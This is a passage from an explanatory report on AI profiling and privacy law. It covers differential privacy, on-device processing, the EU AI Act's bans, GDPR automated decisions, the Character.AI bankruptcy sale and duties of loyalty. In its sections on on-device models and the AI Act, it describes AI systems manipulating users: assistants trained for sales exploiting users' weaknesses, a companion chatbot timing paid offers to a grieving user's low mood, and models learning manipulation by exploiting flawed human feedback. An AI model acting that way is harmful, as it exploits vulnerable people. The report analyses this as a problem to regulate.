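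Long records are harder still to group. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations, and a year of purchases contains far more than 30 facts. To group such records, the publisher would have to remove so much detail that they would be almost useless. Grouping therefore weakens selection by outsiders only when records are short and simple, and it does not limit what the organisation that holds the originals can do with them.

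### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes another approach, which is to add randomness so that the result hardly depends on any one person. A procedure *M* has this property if

*Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]*

for every set of possible results *S* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much that record can change the chance of any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference at all, and larger values allow it to make more.

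Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, is the simplest example. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

Someone who has taken drugs says yes with a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone who hasn't says yes with a probability of 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A yes therefore triples the odds that the person has taken drugs, but that person can always attribute the answer to the coin.

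The researchers can still recover the total. If *p* is the true share of drug takers and 40% of people say yes, then

*0.40 = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p)*

which gives *p* = 30%. With 10,000 people, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth, but with 100 it could be almost 20 points off. Someone who says yes has a 56% chance of having taken drugs, up from 30% before she answered.

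Asking the same question repeatedly weakens this protection. If Hanne answered ten times, tossing new coins each time, the values of ε would add up to about 11, and anyone who saw all the answers could be almost certain of the truth. Longitudinal data create the same problem because they describe the same person repeatedly.

Differential privacy works for statistics because a statistician doesn't need to know about any particular person, but a useful assistant has to respond to the personal facts that differential privacy is supposed to hide. A pharmacy app, for example, must tell a customer that her tablets run out on Thursday and not tell her neighbour the same thing. Suppose the app shows that message with a probability of 99% if her record says so and 1% if it doesn't. Then the privacy-loss parameter ε must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6, which means that seeing the message could multiply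 an observer's odds that her tablets run out on Thursday by 99.

The method weakens selection by people who see only the published results. If people add the noise themselves, as in the survey, it also weakens selection by whoever collects the answers. It does much less against influence. A company could still learn from properly protected data that bereaved people who are awake at night accept low offers, because the pattern would hold with or without Hanne's record. The company could then use that knowledge to influence her.

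### Keeping the data away from the company

An assistant that needs information about its user can still keep it from the company that made the assistant, for example by processing it on the user's own device. Hanne's prescription reminder needs only her refill dates and a calendar, which her phone can store. Phones can also run small language models, but the most capable models are far too large for them.

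Sealed cloud processing is meant to extend this protection to large models. The phone encrypts a request so that only a server running a particular program can read it. Before sending anything, the phone checks a signed statement from the server's hardware about which program it is running. The server then answers the request and erases it, and the company's staff can't look inside the server. Apple introduced such a system, called Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Users still have to trust the hardware, and outside experts have to inspect the program, because the program named in the statement could itself leak data.

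Both methods make selection much harder, because there is no central database to search for everyone who fits a description. Police could seize Hanne's phone, but they would have to seize each person's phone separately. A government might get around this by forcing the manufacturer to change the software on every phone, though that would be harder to hide than a request for a database.

Neither method does much to prevent influence by the assistant itself. A model on Hanne's phone has as much information about her as one in the cloud would, and if its developer trained it to win sales or approval, it could use her weaknesses in the same way. Sealing the conversations could make such behaviour harder to discover, since neither researchers nor the company would see them.

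Many chatbots offer a simpler option, temporary chats, which they leave out of the user's history and memory. This weakens influence that depends on knowing the user over time, but not influence within a single conversation. In the simulated therapy experiment, the model often identified who was vulnerable without a stored profile. Temporary chats weaken selection only once the provider has deleted its own copy, which it may keep for a while to check for misuse. The setting also doesn't control what trackers on the page collect.

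### Rewriting the question

Users can also reword their questions to reveal less. Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's memories, built a tool called Attribution Shield that warns users when a question may reveal something sensitive and suggests a more neutral version. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

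They tested two versions of the tool on about 36 questions and had GPT-4o compare each original question with its rewrite. GPT-4o judged that 94.4% of the rewrites from one version, and all of those from the other, connected the topic less closely to the user. Human checkers broadly agreed, and judged the answers still useful in 87% to 91% of cases.

Dash and colleagues describe this as preventing attribution, but their test showed only that the rewrites revealed less than the originals. Nobody in the test tried to infer the hidden fact. A provider would reasonably guess that someone who asks how to quit cannabis uses it, even though they may be asking for a friend, and five such questions from the same account would strengthen that guess. The tool may still weaken influence by keeping a confession out of the chatbot's memory, and it makes selection less certain. Dash and colleagues ran the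 models on their institute's servers, but a user who relied on somebody else's server would have to send it the original question.

### What minimization cannot reach

Others already have copies of many records. A company can delete its own copy of Hanne's data but can't recall the copies it has sold. Some old records also stay useful longer than others. A ten-year-old address is little use to a burglar, but ten-year-old purchases may still show how thrifty someone is, because such traits change slowly.

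Deleting an inference may not help if the company keeps the records behind it. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that chatbot memories are usually kept in ordinary searchable storage, so legal duties to correct and delete personal data may well apply to them. California law also treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. But when Dash and colleagues ran their imitation of ChatGPT's memory on all the users' messages, it produced many notes that ChatGPT had not saved, and a slightly larger share of them were sensitive. Anyone who keeps the messages can therefore recreate deleted notes. Removing what a model has learned from someone's data during training is harder still, because that knowledge is spread across billions of numbers.

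Other people also reveal information about Hanne. Suppose 20 of her friends have her number in their phones, and each has a one-in-five chance of sharing their contacts with a social network. The chance that none of them does is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Her brother may post about the funeral, or tell his own chatbot that she isn't coping. In 2014, Kogan's app similarly collected data about Facebook users who had never installed it, through friends who had. One person's caution therefore does little against either route, though a law that limits collection from everyone avoids this problem.

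Many people would also rather have an assistant that remembers. Under Maryland's rule or the GDPR, Hanne's pharmacy could keep her refill dates because she asked for reminders, but it would have little justification for keeping anything else. A general assistant is harder to limit, because its user may ask about her job in the morning and her blood pressure in the evening, and almost any fact could be useful later. Filtering memories strictly by topic has a drawback too, since models in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues then failed to use most of the helpful ones.

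Data minimization offers the least protection against governments. The GDPR does not apply to police investigations of crimes, which a separate EU directive covers, and it allows companies to process data when another law requires them to. A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order applied to new conversations for several months. The users were not accused of anything, and most had no connection with the case.

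Minimization can still limit what a government gets from companies, because a company can't hand over data it never collected. But a tax office needs to know people's incomes, and a benefits office needs to know who lives with whom. A government could keep each of these records for a good reason and then use them together to choose whom to punish.

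## Which rules limit what may be done with a profile?

A law can forbid a tax office to pass its records to the police, even if the office needs those records for its own work. Such rules limit what the holder of a profile may do with data it already has. The European Union has the broadest set of these rules, while the United States relies on older federal laws and newer state ones.

### Three bans in the EU's AI Act

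The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans three practices that often depend on profiles. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by a German regulator. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To impose one, a regulator has to prove every element of a ban:

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) | Social scoring, Article 5(1)(c) |
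|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits |
| Effect | Impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she otherwise would not have made | Materially distorts her behaviour | Leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
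| Harm | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | No further harm needed |

The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude lawful persuasion and any manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm from the Act's ban on manipulation. They don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself.

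### A chatbot that waits for a bad mood

Suppose Hanne starts using a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend. The app estimates her mood from her messages and offers her an €8 monthly subscription when she is feeling low, without disclosing that it timed the offer to her mood.

The app probably uses a manipulative technique, since the timing is hidden and relies on her low mood. The company may not have planned this, but the guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, for example by exploiting flaws in human feedback. A regulator could apply the amplifier test to the app's sales to show that the timing changes decisions. If 5% of users accept the offer when they are low and 2% accept it when it arrives at a random moment, the timing adds three percentage points to the acceptance rate.

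Significant harm would be much harder to prove. With 10 million users, those three percentage points mean 300,000 extra subscribers and almost €29 million a year, but each subscriber loses only €96 a year. The manipulation ban also covers harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try adding up the small losses, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that. Significant harm would be easier to prove if the app drained someone's savings or discouraged her from seeing her friends.

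The vulnerability ban applies even if the company is open about what it does, but it may not protect Hanne. Under the guidelines, loneliness and similar troubles that anyone might have do not count as a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting them may still break the manipulation ban. Long-term depression could count as a disability and heavy debt as an economic situation, but grief alone would probably not be enough. The ban also protects a 15-year-old because of her age.

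The social scoring ban would matter if the app sold its record of Hanne's moods to an insurer that then raised her premium, because she wasn't talking to the app to get insurance. The regulator would not have to show that the higher premium did her significant harm. The ban does not stop a lender from using relevant financial records for a lawful credit score.

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices may suit the case better. If a trader knowingly uses a customer's misfortune to influence her decision, and the misfortune is serious enough to impair her judgement, the directive treats this as a sign of undue influence. A regulator would not have to prove significant harm or that the trader used AI.

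As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have fined anyone under the three bans. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, but under the GDPR. It found that the company had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and did not check users' ages.

### Decisions made by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such decisions if it needs to for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let the person request human review and contest the result. A country can also authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards.

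Organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by having one calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked.

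The same court ruled in 2025, in an Austrian case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how a company used their data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

These rulings help most when a score produced by someone else largely settles the outcome. It is less clear whether they cover a flag that only starts an investigation, as in the Dutch childcare model. A human reviewer may also simply accept the machine's result. Article 22 rarely applies when profiles are used to influence people, because most advertisements don't affect anyone seriously enough. However, Europe's data protection authorities have said that repeatedly advertising expensive loans to people in financial trouble could have a serious enough effect.

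### Political advertising

Since October 2025, another EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and a notice that states who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Advertisers may target people with political ads online only by using data collected directly from them, and only with their separate consent to that use. They may not use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, to profile anyone for this purpose. These rules would have prohibited Cambridge Analytica's use of data on people whose friends had installed an app.

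Google and Meta responded by ending sales of political advertisements in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Even a party that wants to show everyone the same advertisement can no longer buy one on their services. Since profiles added little in most experiments on political persuasion, the withdrawal probably removed far more ordinary campaigning than manipulation. It may hurt new parties most, because they have fewer followers and less access to television. It is unclear whether the regulation covers a chatbot company that slants its own answers.

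### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under the original plan, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if they could be used to identify someone. A broker that stored Hanne's movements under a device number might then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it because it couldn't name her, even though another company could easily link the number to her.

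National governments rejected that change and kept the current definition of personal data in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. But they supported an exception that would let companies process sensitive data, with added safeguards, when developing and operating AI systems, and they would allow more cookies without consent, for example to measure audiences (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says the governments' position creates "massive loopholes for AI". The governments cannot start negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament has agreed its own position.

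### What American agencies may do with records

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main general limit on how US federal agencies use people's records. An agency must publish a notice describing each set of files it searches by a person's name or identifying number. It may not share someone's record without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data. Agencies announce these uses themselves, so an agency that describes its purpose broadly can share a great deal.

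The Act also restricts records of how people exercise their freedom of speech, but has an exception for authorised law enforcement. A 1988 amendment covers agencies that compare databases to check benefits. If Hanne lived in the United States and a match suggested that she was hiding an inheritance, the agency would generally have to verify the information and give her a chance to respond before stopping her payments.

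The law is hard to enforce. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, and people who sue for damages must usually show that the agency broke it intentionally or wilfully. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that they must also have lost money, so distress alone is not enough.

Government agencies can buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of someone's location history. Some agencies argue that the ruling doesn't apply to location data that brokers sell to anyone who pays, since nobody is forced to hand it over. Critics reply that the ruling protects people's movements, and that people lose just as much privacy when police buy their location history as when police demand it.

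Advisers to the US intelligence agencies warned in a 2022 report that commercially available personal data could be used for blackmail and stalking if the wrong people obtained it. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop government agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed the bill. Montana adopted its own ban in 2025, but it does not bind federal agencies.

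### State laws on prices and scores

New York requires many sellers to label personalized prices with the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Shoppers can learn from the label when to compare prices, but not whether anyone else paid less. The label may do little for people too tired or desperate to shop around. In experiments, warnings about targeting did not remove the effect of political advertisements matched to their recipients, though prices are easier to compare than arguments.

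Texas has banned social scoring by state and local government bodies since January 2026. Its law resembles the EU ban but covers only AI systems that an agency uses intending to give people a social score. It doesn't cover private companies or federal agencies. An agency could probably still flag people for investigation if it didn't rate their general conduct.

### When a company sells its users' secrets

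A company can promise its users more than the law requires, but the promise may not last if the company is sold. Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell its platform along with the chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that some users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. The company stored each chat with the user's profile and internet address, plus a risk score if it had flagged the user.

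Character.AI had said in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot that told users it was a "safe, confidential space" (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

The first bidder offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that its contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again, and that the privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that Character.AI asked the court to keep the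 name of its financial backer secret.

In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. They argued that bankruptcy does not suspend privacy law and that any sale should leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

American bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data, it can normally sell the data only after an independent ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the court has considered whether the sale would break other laws. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that in one case the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after pressure from the states.

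Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says that user data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. It also says that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the new owner is committed to high privacy standards.

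Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but the deal still includes adults' sensitive chats. It may also include messages from people who gave a false age, or who wrote them at 16 and have since turned 18. The price is low for such intimate data. Even if the brand, apps and AI models were worth nothing, $32 million would be about $1.70 for each of the remaining 19 million American accounts.

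The sale resembles that of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt in 2025. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips compares the two industries because both collect and reuse some of people's most intimate data. General privacy laws still apply to a new owner, but people who trusted the old company with their data have little control over who holds it next.

### A duty of loyalty

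Some legal scholars would rather regulate the relationship between a company and its users than list forbidden techniques. In 2016 Jack Balkin of Yale argued that companies entrusted with people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. A doctor may use what she knows about a patient to treat him, but not to sell him something he doesn't need.

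Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), which proposes forbidding companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust those companies. The companion app would probably break this duty by timing its offers for Hanne's worst evenings, even though she lost only €96. The duty would still allow her pharmacy to send the reminder she had asked for.

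Lina Khan, who became head of the FTC two years later, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users spend more time or money than is good for them. A doctor doesn't normally earn more by keeping patients ill, but a company that depends on targeted advertising has a conflict of interest in nearly everything it does. They also worried that a vague duty would make large platforms look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or limiting their business models.

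Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first. That answers the objection about shareholders, but not the one about business models. The duty would change little unless courts enforced loyalty strictly, and then much targeted advertising might be illegal. Lawmakers could make the duty more precise by banning particular acts, such as timing offers for when a user is distressed, but they could also ban those acts without calling the company a fiduciary.

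A duty based on trust hardly applies to data brokers, because most people have never heard of the companies that sell their records. It also isn't designed for a government that uses profiles to find and punish people.

### Who checks the government?

Many rules on government AI require an official to review what the machine recommends. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can supervise it properly. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. Amnesty International called for independent oversight in its report on the Dutch childcare scandal. A useful overseer would need access to the model and its logs, and the power to switch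 it off.

The rules are weakest where a government invokes national security. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of its three bans would stop an intelligence agency from scoring people. The GDPR has a similar exemption. America's Privacy Act lets the CIA and law enforcement agencies exempt many of their files from important parts of the law.

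Secret intelligence work can still be subject to outside checks. British intelligence agencies generally need a warrant to keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them, and a judicial commissioner must approve the minister's decision to issue the warrant. Parliament loosened these rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy.

A government may be able to remove or control the people who check it. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democratic members, leaving the board with one member and unable to do much of its work.

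A law's wording can matter little without independent enforcement, as China shows. Its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law forbids unreasonable price differences based on automated decisions and lets people refuse important decisions that a machine makes alone. The law also applies to government bodies, but if one breaks it, a higher government body or the state's own data regulators are responsible for ordering it to comply.
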